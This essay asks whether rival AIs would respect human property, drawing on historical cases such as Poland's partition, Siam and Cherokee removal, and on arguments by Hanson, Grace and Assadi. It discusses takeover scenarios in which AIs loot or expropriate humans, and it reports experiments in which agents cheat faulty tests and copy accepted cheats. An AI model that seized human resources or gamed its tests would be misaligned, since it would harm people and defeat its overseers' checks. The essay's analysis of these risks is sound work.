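The whaling countries would have earned more in the long run by catching fewer whales, but a whale that a Norwegian crew spared was quite likely to be caught by a Soviet factory ship. A beekeeper who looks after a hive keeps the honey, but nobody owned the whales, so none of the rival countries had much reason to conserve them. The countries agreed on national shares in 1962, when few blue whales were left. They voted for a general moratorium twenty years later, after whale oil had lost most of its market and much of the public had grown fond of whales.

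Rivalry between powers can therefore harm a third party more than their indifference would, even when the third party is useful to them. Unlike whales, humans start with their own property and governments, but many colonised peoples had these too.

### A prophet who trusted European law

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the AI 2027 forecast, once imagined a prophet in a Native American tribe before the Europeans had taken over. The prophet reasons that the European nations must have laws to keep the peace among themselves. The tribe can register as a nation, sign treaties, make alliances and rely on the same balance of power as everyone else. (Kokotajlo was making fun of the economist Robin Hanson, who hopes that humans can retire safely under whatever law robots use among themselves.)

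Kokotajlo thought the prophet would have been disastrously wrong, because Europeans fought one another constantly and still divided up much of the world. He expects something similar from AIs. They might compete fiercely, or even go to war, and still leave humans out of whatever deal they reach.

The Berlin Conference is probably his best example. Fourteen governments sent delegates to discuss trade and territory in Africa between November 1884 and February 1885, and none of the delegates represented an African ruler. They agreed that a power claiming a new stretch of coast had to notify the others and establish real authority there, though contrary to popular belief they did not draw most of the continent's borders. The new rules made war between Europeans less likely, but they also gave each government a reason to claim territory quickly.

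The delegates even promised to watch over the preservation of the native peoples. For years nobody enforced that promise in the Congo, where King Leopold II of Belgium ran a private colony whose rubber trade depended on forced labour. Several million people may have died. The other powers had trading interests in the Congo, but most of the pressure that eventually made Leopold give it up came from missionaries, journalists and campaigners who were appalled by the treatment of its people.

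Ethiopia kept its independence when its emperor, Menelik II, defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896, using rifles he had bought from several European countries, including Italy. European rivalry had given him a choice of suppliers, but he still needed an army that could win the battle.

The prophet expected Europeans to extend their law to outsiders, but that law did not protect even Poland, a large European state with ambassadors and treaties, from being divided by its neighbours. In 1772 Austria was alarmed by Russia's gains in a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Frederick II of Prussia proposed that all three should take land from Poland instead of fighting each other. Poland lost nearly a third of its territory. It made an alliance with Prussia in 1790, but when Russia invaded two years later, Prussia refused to help and then joined Russia in taking more. The three neighbours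 took the rest in 1795, and Poland did not become independent again until 1918.

The Polish case is close to what critics fear from rival AIs. The three powers distrusted one another, but they found it convenient to settle their differences by dividing Poland's land into roughly equal shares, so that none had to worry that another would gain too much.

Rival powers once made Japan return Chinese territory, but China benefited little. Japan defeated China in 1895 and took the Liaodong Peninsula, which commands the sea approach to Beijing. Russia, Germany and France made Japan give it back, and China paid Japan extra compensation for its return. Three years later Russia forced China to lease it the tip of the same peninsula, while Germany, Britain and France obtained leases elsewhere. In 1900 eight competing powers sent troops to put down the Boxer Rebellion together. China remained a state,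 and rivalry among the powers was one reason why none of them took over the whole country.

### Siam and other buffer states

Siam, now Thailand, is the usual example of a country that rivalry saved. By the 1890s Britain ruled Burma to the west and France ruled Vietnam and Cambodia to the east. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claims east of the Mekong. Britain did not fight for those lands, but it did not want a long border with France in Southeast Asia. In 1896 the two powers agreed to keep their troops out of the river basin at the centre of the country.

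King Chulalongkorn used the time to build a modern administration, hire advisers from several countries so as not to depend on one, and trade outlying territory for better terms. France took more land in 1907, and Britain took four Malay states in 1909. Foreigners in Siam also had the right to appear before their own consuls' courts. Still, Siam kept both its king and its heartland, which none of its neighbours did.

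In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that buffer states, those lying between two rivals as Siam did, were more likely to disappear than other states. She listed roughly two hundred states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000 and used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to see which ones disappeared. Sixty-six did, most of them by force.

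Fazal's explanation is that each rival might be happy to leave the buffer state alone if it could be sure the other would too. Neither can be sure, and the one that moves second may find an enemy on its border, so each has a reason to take the buffer first. Conquests of whole states became very rare after 1945, which Fazal attributes largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported.

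Her list covers only recognised states, so it omits many of the peoples whom Europeans colonised. Buffer states also tend to lie in dangerous regions, and no statistical model can fully separate the effect of the region from that of the rivalry. Even so, her finding weakens the argument from Siam, because buffer states should have survived longer than other states if being between rivals usually protected a country.

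Belgium is a better case for the optimists, though it also shows that a rival's protection can be sincere and effective without sparing the protected country from war. Five great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, and when Germany invaded in 1914, Britain went to war. Sympathy for Belgium mattered, but British governments had also long wanted to keep a strong enemy from controlling the coast opposite England. Belgium recovered its independence in 1918, after four years of occupation and some of the worst fighting in Europe.

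### Native nations before and after the rivals left

For much of the eighteenth century, Native American nations did what Kokotajlo's prophet recommended, and it often worked. In 1701 the Iroquois Confederacy made peace with the French at Montreal and renewed its friendship with the English at Albany. For about half a century it mostly stayed out of their wars while accepting gifts, guns and trade goods from both. Neither empire could risk driving the Iroquois into an alliance with the other. Farther south, the Creek leader Alexander McGillivray signed a treaty with Spain in 1784 and another with the United States in 1790.

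Native nations were quickly treated worse when one of the rivals was defeated. France lost Canada in 1760, and the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, soon cut back on gifts and gunpowder because he no longer had to outbid the French. Nations around the Great Lakes rose in 1763 and captured most of the British forts in the region. Britain resumed its gifts and tried to stop colonists from settling west of the Appalachians. By fighting, the nations won back for a while some of what the rivalry had given them.

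After the American Revolution, Native nations could again play two powers against each other, but Britain was an unreliable ally. It handed the lands south of the Great Lakes to the United States in 1783 without mentioning its allies who lived there. In 1794 an American army defeated a confederacy of Native nations near a British fort. The retreating warriors ran to the fort, but its commander kept the gates shut because letting them in might have started a war with the United States. During the War of 1812, Britain proposed a permanent Native territory between Canada and the United States, then dropped the demand to get a peace treaty.

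Spain left Florida in 1821. By then no European power was willing to arm the Native nations of the American Southeast, and nine years later Congress passed the Indian Removal Act. This sequence fits what Native leaders understood, that they could bargain best when two empires wanted their help. It doesn't prove that rivalry had restrained the Americans, because by 1830 there were also far more settlers, and cotton had made the land much more valuable.

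### Assadi on conquest

Assadi, who reads the history of conquest more hopefully, told Filan on AXRP that an advanced society seldom takes everything or kills everyone when it conquers a less advanced one. The British left many Indian princes with their lands and titles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept theirs until 1948, after the British had gone. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. Mongol leaders reportedly considered killing the people of conquered northern China and turning the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, argued that taxing the people would be better.

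Filan thought conquest had often meant slavery, at least under the Romans. Assadi replied that even the Romans did not usually enslave whole populations or take most of their land, and that cases such as Carthage were exceptions.

Assadi is right that total expropriation has been unusual, but the conquerors in these examples held back because they wanted the conquered people's work, obedience or money, not because of a rival. Assadi explained that the Spanish kept Aztec nobles because they made the country easier to run. The British found princes useful for the same reason, and Yelü Chucai's argument worked because Chinese farmers could pay taxes. An argument like his would be much harder to make if AIs no longer needed human labour.

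Conquerors who want land for their own people, by contrast, have little use for the people already living on it. This case poses the most difficulty for Assadi's account.

Assadi contrasts Thomas Jefferson's policy toward Native nations with Andrew Jackson's. Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which Assadi thinks might have let them live on about a tenth of their land and trade the rest for tools and training. The Cherokee adopted both modern farming and a government modelled on that of the United States. But Jackson, who became president in 1829, supported their removal, during which about 4,000 of roughly 16,000 Cherokee are thought to have died. Assadi attributes the removal to racist ideology and to the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. Assadi also argues that it was a mistake even for American self-interest, because it taught other nations not to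 trust American promises and made later wars more costly.

It is hard to say whether the losses outweighed the gains. Georgia got land with gold and good soil, while others paid for the later wars in the West. Despite the distrust, the United States signed many more treaties with Native nations before Congress ended the practice in 1871. By then the nations had nobody else to sign with, whereas in Assadi's picture of many AIs, a party that breaks its word can lose business to a competitor.

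The Cherokee had also done most of what one could ask of a weaker party. They had traded with Europeans for more than a century, held treaties, published a newspaper, fought beside Jackson in 1814 and won in the Supreme Court in 1832. Assadi concludes from the history of conquest that AIs are more likely to expropriate humans if a powerful AI society meets us suddenly, and less likely if many kinds of AI develop gradually in mixed organisations, but the Cherokee were removed after long contact.

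Filan saw another danger in the story, which is that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. One successful expropriation could give other AIs less reason to hold back. Suppose expropriation would never quite be rational for any AI, but each has a 0.5 percent chance of trying it anyway. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 39 percent with a hundred AIs and over 90 percent with five hundred. So adding rivals could make matters worse unless they also restrain one another.

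Assadi agreed that such a chain reaction was somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers. Filan replied that the United States would have struggled to police its own president. Assadi blamed this on a bad political system or voters with bad preferences, and granted that an AI that saw humans the way Jackson saw Native Americans would be dangerous even if it had property rights. But Assadi does not think this is the usual argument about AI risk, which concerns what an AI would do for practical reasons rather than out of hatred.

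That reply may be too large a concession. Settlers could want Cherokee farms without hating the Cherokee, much as a misaligned AI could want the same land for solar panels without hating the people living there.

### Tasmania

Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which total expropriation benefited the stronger side. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its small population lost many technologies, perhaps including fire-making, though scholars dispute that. British settlers and Aboriginal Tasmanians killed one another in scattered fighting during the early nineteenth century, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. Thousands of people today trace their descent from Aboriginal Tasmanians, many through women whom seal hunters took to nearby islands.

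Assadi stresses that the gap in technology was enormous, that the two peoples had never shared a system of property, and that the Tasmanians had no authorities who could negotiate. The last claim is doubtful. The government sent George Augustus Robinson to talk to the remaining bands in the early 1830s, and he persuaded most of them to surrender, apparently by promising that they could one day go home. The Tasmanians could make an agreement, but they had no way to make the British keep it.

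Rivalry between Britain and France also harmed the Tasmanians. A French expedition explored the island's coast in 1802, and the British governor in Sydney sent settlers the next year because he worried that France might claim it. Fazal describes the same rush to take territory before a rival does in the case of buffer states.

Filan pointed out that the gap between AIs and humans will presumably become as large as the one in Tasmania. Assadi agreed but expects humans and AIs to have shared a property system for a long time by then.

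Jefferson's plan would have taken most of the land while leaving its owners alive and perhaps better off. Assadi thought the plan was economically rational, though not necessarily just. Filan then asked whether AIs might likewise leave humans alive but start a war in which humans lost, say, a tenth of their property. Assadi thought such a war much more likely if people refused to let AIs own anything. Humans might then end up with something, but less than they were due. Assadi also expects wars and revolutions to continue among future states with mixed populations of humans and AIs, and some people to lose their property in them.

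### What the more fortunate peoples had

Rivalry helped a weaker people most when its neighbours wanted a buffer between them rather than a shared border. Britain and France had reason to leave central Siam alone, whereas Poland's neighbours were willing to share borders and divided it up. Rival AIs might not need a buffer, since several could run in the same data centre. Even if they wanted land between them, they would not need people to live on it.

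The fortunate peoples also had something that both rivals wanted, and they could withhold it from either one. The Iroquois had warriors and good relations with other nations. Humans may be in a similar position in the early years of powerful AI, when they still own the power stations and decide who may build new ones. An AI that mistreated them could lose out to one that did not. This advantage would shrink as the AIs learned to supply themselves, much as the Iroquois lost influence when Britain no longer had a French enemy.

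Being able to fight helped weaker peoples, even those with little hope of winning a long war, as long as the fighting used up something the stronger side could not easily spare. The Tasmanians fought hard, but their resistance did not bring them a lasting settlement.

Native leaders, Menelik and Chulalongkorn could also learn from the powers that threatened them. Menelik's soldiers used European rifles as effectively as Europeans did. Chulalongkorn sent his sons to European schools and military academies, and they came home to help run a modern state. It is unclear how humans could learn enough to catch up with a superintelligence.

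## Would AIs keep human property safe in order to keep their own safe?

The best reply to the comparison with animals is probably that humans and AIs will start out under the same property law. If robbing humans made every owner's property less secure, AIs might leave human property alone for purely selfish reasons.

### A comfortable retirement among robots

Robin Hanson made this case in 2009, after asking his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots that were easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts mostly agreed that giving robots the right values was very important. Hanson thought even the experts were missing the main point, which was law.

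He compared choosing robots to choosing a new country. People who had to emigrate would want a place where employers valued their skills, shops sold good things cheaply, and the authorities kept thieves in check. They would not look for a nation of sickly, stupid people to feel superior to, and few would choose by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values. Someone retiring abroad would care less about the employers but just as much about the thieves.

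Hanson expects humans to be like these retirees once robots are vastly more capable than people. Humans would have little to sell, but in such a rich world even modest savings could buy a comfortable life. His prediction depends on robots keeping the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves. If a separate law covered humans, robots could repeal it without making themselves any less secure.

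One reader answered that people who can build robots to obey the law can presumably give them other good values as well. But in Hanson's argument, robots without any built-in respect for law could still keep it simply because they would all suffer if it collapsed.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asked why working people today do not kill retirees and take their property. Organising the killing would take a lot of resources, so the victims would have to be rich enough to make it worthwhile. Doing it once would also make it easier to do again, giving everyone more reason to fear being next. Hanson had written in 1994 that if short people killed all the tall people tonight, blond people might be killed next week.

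Retirees also have friends and business partners among the people who would have to attack them, so retirees would hear of a plot early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim. Hanson noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore wanted uploads, or digital copies of human minds, to live, work and borrow money among ordinary people, and he thought it unwise to banish uploads or treat them as property.

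The example of retirees is encouraging, but retirees are also the parents of the people who might rob them, and most workers hope to retire one day. No AI will ever become an elderly human, so something else would have to make AIs see what happened to humans as a sign of what could happen to AIs.

Hanson later suggested, in *Chalmers Reply #2*, focusing on retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations would save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. If courts enforced these contracts consistently for long enough, later generations would hesitate to break them, because so much else would depend on people keeping contracts. The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed the more demanding ideal of AIs that would provably always have benign values and build only benign successors. Hanson thought his own approach far easier but accepted that it might not work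 in every scenario.

Courts enforce wills even though the dead can't sue or fight back, so wills are a precedent for protecting the property of people who can't defend it themselves. But heirs can sue and fight back, and humans living off their savings might have no such allies.

### Why looters would have to fear one another

Katja Grace at first found Hanson's idea unlikely, but changed her mind "somewhat" after working out how law protects the weak. She began with the case of one AI and one person, in which the AI should take the person's property whenever it is worth more, after the cost of stealing it, than anything the person would produce with it. If there are many powerful parties, the AI must also consider how the others will respond.

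Suppose there is no law and no party is stronger than all the others combined. The strongest coalition takes what it likes until a stronger one forms. The fighting makes the group poorer overall, but it continues because the strongest coalition at any given time gains by robbing the rest. Law can end this if the members of a very large group promise in advance to side with whoever is attacked. A strong party that robs a weak one then has to fight a much stronger group.

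The promise holds as long as the AIs holding most of the group's power intend to keep it. Would-be looters must therefore win over a majority, measured by power, at about the same time. They have to recruit in secret, and anyone they approach can report them. The majority may even punish those who merely kept quiet, so the safest response to an invitation is to refuse and report it. A larger conspiracy is closer to success, but it is also easier to discover and more alarming to outsiders. This could work even among completely selfish AIs, as long as they cannot plot in perfect secrecy.

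If the looters succeed, they will belong to a smaller group whose members have just learned that a majority will join in robbing a minority. Each will expect the others to join in again, so the next plot will be easier to organise, and many of the looters will have a real chance of being its victims. If some are strong enough to feel sure of staying on the winning side, the rest have even more reason to worry and to refuse to take part. This step requires the looters to have foresight and to be unsure where the looting will stop, but again it doesn't require empathy. They might not be unsure if there were an obvious line between AIs and humans.

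A simple calculation shows how much fear it would take to deter them. Suppose humans own a tenth of all wealth and the AIs own the rest in equal parts. Dividing up the human share would make each AI about 11 percent richer. If it also gave each AI a 10 percent chance of losing everything later, the gain and the loss would cancel out. For an AI that cares only about its average wealth, looting pays if

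added risk of losing everything < human share of all wealth.

If humans owned only 1 percent of all property, a 1 percent risk of losing their own property would be enough to deter the AIs from looting. So fear of the precedent would protect humans least at the start, when they own nearly everything, and more as the AIs grow rich. But AIs will still need human help at the start. The rule also leaves out the losses from fighting and the damage to the economy, which would both make looting less attractive.

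Grace also named two things that keep human law stable but AIs might lack. One is compassion, since most people would refuse to rob a helpless minority even if life went back to normal afterwards. The other is conformity, which supports whatever arrangement exists, although it could speed up a collapse once enough people had changed sides.

It is hard to know how much compassion contributes to keeping property safe, because every society we can study is full of compassionate people. Sociopaths mostly leave others alone, but they live among people who would punish them if they didn't. Grace suggested looking at groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Societies often treat these groups terribly, but Grace's impression, without extensive research, was that they would fare much worse without law. The Cherokee are a discouraging case because they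 won in the Supreme Court and still lost their land.

Grace's mechanism weakens as power becomes more concentrated. Three AIs that held as much power as everyone else combined could plan a takeover much more easily than millions of people. But having powerless members should not by itself make law unstable, as long as there are many powerful members and it is hard to organise a majority of them to break the law.

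### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi reached a similar conclusion in an essay published at the end of 2025 and revised in January 2026. Alaska's property, excluding federal property, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason they don't seize Alaska is that every other owner would wonder whose property would be taken next. A restaurant owner who expects to lose the restaurant tomorrow has little reason to clean the floors today. The people who seized Alaska would therefore find less to buy with what they had taken.

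Russia under the Bolsheviks is the main historical example. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the government nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and suppressed private trade. Lenin expected Russia to become the greatest state in the world within half a year. According to figures Assadi gave on AXRP, industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people.

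Russia was also fighting a civil war straight after a world war, so the seizures cannot explain the whole collapse. Even if they did, they would be a poor model for what AIs might do to humans. The Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it and factories from the people who ran them, whereas the humans in Assadi's future are rentiers who produce nothing.

Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a closer parallel. Under American occupation, the government made landlords sell most of the land they rented out, for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. Farming did not collapse, and the economy grew quickly in the following decades. The landlords kept their lives and some of their land, and the new owners had secure title, so Japan was far from abolishing property. But the case suggests that a government can take a great deal from people who live on rent without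 making everyone else too afraid to work.

Assadi argues that property rights do not depend on human instincts. In many hunter-gatherer groups, a skilled hunter who refuses to share meat faces ridicule, then exclusion, and sometimes murder. Large modern economies protect property anyway, because property rights make clear who may use what and let people keep what they earn. Secure property is a focal point, a rule that parties settle on because each expects the others to do so. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could take part by working, investing its wages and buying paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world, but a revolution to seize it could fail.

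Assadi imagines that AIs considering whether to rob humans would think of Martin Niemöller's lines about the people the Nazis came for first. Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor, supported Hitler at first but became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi concludes that people protect themselves by respecting the rights of others. But Niemöller learned this late and many of his contemporaries never did, so AIs would need more foresight than those people had.

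### The fear of becoming obsolete

On AXRP, Filan's doubts about owners who produce nothing led to the further objection that AIs could rob those owners and leave productive ones alone.

Assadi answered by imagining three types of AI, all of which have work to do. Type A is the weakest, B is better and C is the best. One day the type A AIs will be obsolete too, but they will still own whatever they have saved. They will then be in the position that humans are in now, so they have good reason to oppose a rule that the strong may rob anyone who has stopped being useful. This fills the gap in the example of retirees, because AIs can become old AIs even though they cannot become old humans.

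The argument works only if AIs keep improving after they have overtaken humans. Filan thought this plausible, but could also imagine them eventually reaching physical limits. Assadi replied that the economy might keep changing even then. The AIs best at making one fashionable rubber bracelet may not be best at making the next, so an AI could be displaced even if its engineering could not be improved. Assadi also wondered whether AIs might want to retire, but did not want to rest the argument on that.

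If AIs knew when progress would end, they would have less reason to protect human property, even long before that point. The last generation of AIs would have no successors to fear, so it could rob the generation before it. That generation, expecting to be robbed whatever it did, would have little reason to set a good example by respecting its own predecessors' property, and the same reasoning would apply all the way back to humans. The argument can still hold if nobody knows when progress will end, as long as each generation thinks there is a good chance others will follow.

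AIs that fear being replaced could also try to stop anyone from building their replacements. *AI rights for human safety* describes this danger between humans and AIs as a "Thucydides Trap", in which the currently stronger party attacks before the other can overtake it. The paper does not apply the idea to successive generations of AIs, but it seems to fit them equally well. A AIs might respect human savings in the hope that C AIs will respect theirs, but they would be safer if they could prevent the C AIs from existing.

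### When the strongest AIs have nothing to fear

Filan next supposed that some AIs were as capable as AIs can be. They do 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 percent and humans do none. The strongest AIs will never become obsolete and have enough power to kill everyone else, so they don't need to worry about being next.

Assadi thought the strongest AIs might still worry about a strike. If the weaker AIs saw humans lose everything, they might refuse to work for the same wages, and the strongest AIs could lose more from this than they gained by taking the humans' property. That is possible, but a strike is expensive for those who take part, and each AI would do better if it kept working while the others went on strike. The strongest AIs could also offer the weaker ones a share of the human property to keep working.

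Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors could not do this. If the other US states conquered Alaska, they would get the land but could not fill it with copies of their own people.

One of the two answers Assadi gave in the AXRP conversation was that computers are easier to ruin than land, so weaker AIs about to lose everything might destroy their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. Filan expected owners to guard valuable computers better. Assadi replied that the effort spent on protecting each computer had almost certainly fallen over the history of computing, since people handled the early room-sized machines more carefully. They agreed that the question was open. The trend from those machines to laptops seems weak evidence about data centres that whole populations of AIs depend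 on.

Assadi's other answer was that the economy may always need small, cheap AIs for simple jobs. If the strongest AIs killed the existing ones, they would only have to build more. Filan accepted this. The argument explains why small AIs would still exist, but not why they would still own anything. The strongest AIs could replace them with AIs that did the same work and did not mind being poor.

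A strong AI might also hold back because robbery would ruin its employees, suppliers or customers. That would give it a reason to protect those who were useful to it, but humans would benefit only if the weaker AIs treated an attack on humans as a threat to themselves.

### Safety through trade

Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights resembles Assadi's, but it gives AIs a different reason to keep the peace. *AI rights for human safety* presents a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3,000 units of value if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

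Trade under enforceable contracts gives each side only 3 units per exchange, but it can continue indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than it could have from a surprise attack. Small bargains are also easier to enforce than a single promise not to fight, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce that promise.

The calculation values a unit in the distant future the same as a unit today. The paper suggests that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but the effect could be larger. If each exchange were worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, because of impatience or the chance that trade might end, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000 units, and attacking would yield more. With these payoffs, trading yields more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per exchange. The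 numbers are only illustrative, and since humans and AIs might make millions of exchanges a day, the real discount on each could be tiny.

This model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, so rivalry among AIs plays no part in it. If trade keeps the peace, it can do so with a single AI, whereas Assadi's argument requires many.

Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans had nothing to sell, private law rights would provide no safety, and AIs would do best to seize human resources. AIs might buy land and equipment for a while, but that trade would end when they had bought what they wanted. After that, the rights would protect humans only if human labour remained valuable.

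The paper describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own servers, but maintenance takes computing time away from finding primes. If computer chips are its scarcest resource, it may hire people to do the maintenance, since they don't need chips to live. If energy is its scarcest resource, people compete with it for that energy, and it can find more primes by taking the power stations and letting people starve.

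Assadi's argument is meant for the period after this kind of trade has ended. There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. Findings like this support their proposal more than Assadi's, because each community in those cities had something to offer the other.

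### Whether one broken rule leads to another

Hanson, Grace and Assadi all assume that a successful robbery would make further robberies more likely. Experiments on current AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) offer some indirect evidence on this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads among them.

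Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test. Correct code always failed the test, so an agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Honest agents could submit correct code or report the fault. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Among agents who could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

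Punishment only partly deterred cheating. When agents read in a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. On the first problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

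These results make it more plausible that one visible breach leads to more, but they give much less support to the idea that AIs will hold back because they foresee this. Nobody in the experiments owned or lost anything when a teammate cheated, so the agents had no reason to fear the precedent. The cheat also showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not, so they may have been copying a useful method as well as a norm. An AI that sees others rob humans might join in for the same reasons, which is the chain reaction that worried Filan.

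The property argument also requires breaches to spread from one kind of victim to another, and the evidence for this is mixed. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, most of the difference disappeared. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. If AIs kept the robbery of humans similarly separate from their other dealings, they would have little reason to expect the robbers to rob them next.

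The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. For other agents, a warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had approved the cheat. With the same warning in the team chat, 20 percent cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 percent cheated when the record marked it as accepted. AIs that wanted to police one another, as Assadi hopes, might therefore have to act before the first theft appeared to succeed. The evidence for this is limited, since it comes from programming tasks with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

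### When the argument would hold

Assadi's argument holds only if there are many AIs with separate interests and power is spread among them. A thousand copies of one model might count as a single party if they trusted one another completely. On AXRP, Assadi put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. Assadi attributed much of the remaining risk to the possibility that one AI, or one well-coordinated society of AIs, would quickly outgrow the rest of the economy and no longer depend on it.

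Takeoff also has to be slow. Assadi discusses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that depends on r, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, improvements come faster and faster. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has been above 1 recently, but expects it to be lower if AIs have to improve themselves without new chips or outside data. Assadi therefore gives such acceleration only a 5 to 10 percent chance. People who expect AIs to take over most AI research soon may put it much higher.

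A slow takeoff matters because it gives AIs time to build their own wealth inside human institutions. Assadi expects a long period in which AIs are much better than people at some jobs and worse at others, so AIs and humans need each other. Assadi's evidence was that 2025 models could solve mathematics olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. Models have since become much better at such everyday tasks, so the period may be shorter than Assadi expected.

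Two of the conditions are in tension. AIs must improve fast enough that each expects to become obsolete, but slowly enough that none gets far ahead of the others. Steady progress shared among many developers might satisfy both. If progress came in rare, large jumps, the leading AI could be safe from competition long enough to take what it wanted.

For AIs to have this incentive, they must also live under the same law as humans, and at present AIs are themselves property. Assadi would let AIs with lasting goals earn wages, own land and shares, and refuse work. Filan asked why a company would pay to train an AI that could then keep its earnings. Assadi suggested that companies would either train AIs to want to hand over their wages or keep a stake in the AIs' earnings.

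Filan replied that anyone who could make an AI give away its wages could probably make it do anything else, and then humans would hardly need the protection of property law. Assadi agreed that this would be true if alignment were sure to last. But developers will make and copy many generations of AIs, and the values of later generations may drift from those of the first. Assadi hopes that human property will be safe by then because the AIs will depend on the same law. However, they may depend on it only until they can agree on a version that leaves humans out.

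## Could AIs respect each other's property and not ours?

The property argument works only if AIs would see the robbery of humans as a threat to themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would. In If Anyone Builds It, they point out that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he is a thief. His neighbours would go on lending him tools, because they know he treats hens and people differently. Similarly, AIs could take human property and respect one another's without contradiction.

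AIs may also have less need to judge one another by past conduct. A lender checks a stranger's credit history because she can't see whether he intends to repay. If AIs could inspect each other's minds, an AI that had just robbed every human could show its trading partners that it had no plans to rob them. Assadi's argument is meant for AIs that still have to predict each other's behaviour from past conduct.

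The hen example is less decisive than it seems. The farmer's neighbours have thousands of years of evidence that people who take eggs don't go on to rob their friends, but nobody has seen how AIs behave after robbing humans. Human property titles would also be in the same registers as those of AIs, so taking human property looks more like forging a deed than collecting eggs. An AI that saw this happen might well worry that its own property would be taken next, unless it had a clear reason to think that only humans were in danger.

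### A clean dividing line

Grace defended law but also warned about obvious social boundaries. If a society is split cleanly in two, each member of the stronger side may expect the others to join in robbing the weaker side, so they don't need to plot in secret and risk being reported.

A clear boundary between AIs and humans also gives the looters less reason to fear being the next victims. If no other division is as obvious, they can regard humans as a special case and a sensible place to stop. Looting can then be worthwhile even when humans own very little. Grace therefore thought humans would be safer among a great variety of robots and robot-human mixtures, and that it would be terrible to give AIs and humans separate laws from the start.

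Boundaries have a similar effect in war. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that limited wars depend on "conventional stopping places or dividing lines", such as a coastline, that each side expects the other to respect. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein fears that AIs and humans would lack such lines in a war against each other, because AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory. But AIs that were dividing up human property among themselves would have a very good dividing line, between what belongs to humans and what belongs to AIs.

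In Goldstein's illustrative game, two sides each choose between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is the better choice for any side that thinks the other is more likely than not to choose it too. Two AIs that had just robbed humans might face much the same choice about whether to start robbing each other. If both saw taking only human property as the natural limit, each could easily think the other more likely than not to stop there.

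In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter offered American slavery as a precedent. Property rights benefit almost everyone, the commenter argued, but a group can gain more by writing the rules to exclude others. To do this, it needs enough force and a marker that lets its members unite against outsiders without turning on one another. In the United States, the marker was race. For generations, white Americans bought, sold and inherited enslaved people under laws that kept white property quite secure.

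Another commenter thought this misunderstood how alliances form, since white Germans fought white Englishmen, who were barely different from them, and each side looked for allies among distant foreigners. That is true, but both countries also ruled colonies in Africa at the time, and neither saw the war as a reason to give Africans equal rights. A marker such as race can leave a weaker group unprotected even when the stronger groups that share it fight each other.

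### Three other rules for property

Assadi accepts that the property argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another focal point. Assadi considers three alternatives, in which property would be safe only for a single superintelligence, only for parties with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only for AIs.

A single superintelligence would first have to outgrow everyone else, and Assadi thinks a takeoff fast enough for that is unlikely. A rule that protected only the property of skilled coordinators would be hard to apply if there were many kinds of AI with a wide range of skill. Any cut-off would leave some AIs just above it, and they would have reason to fear that the next cut-off would be higher.

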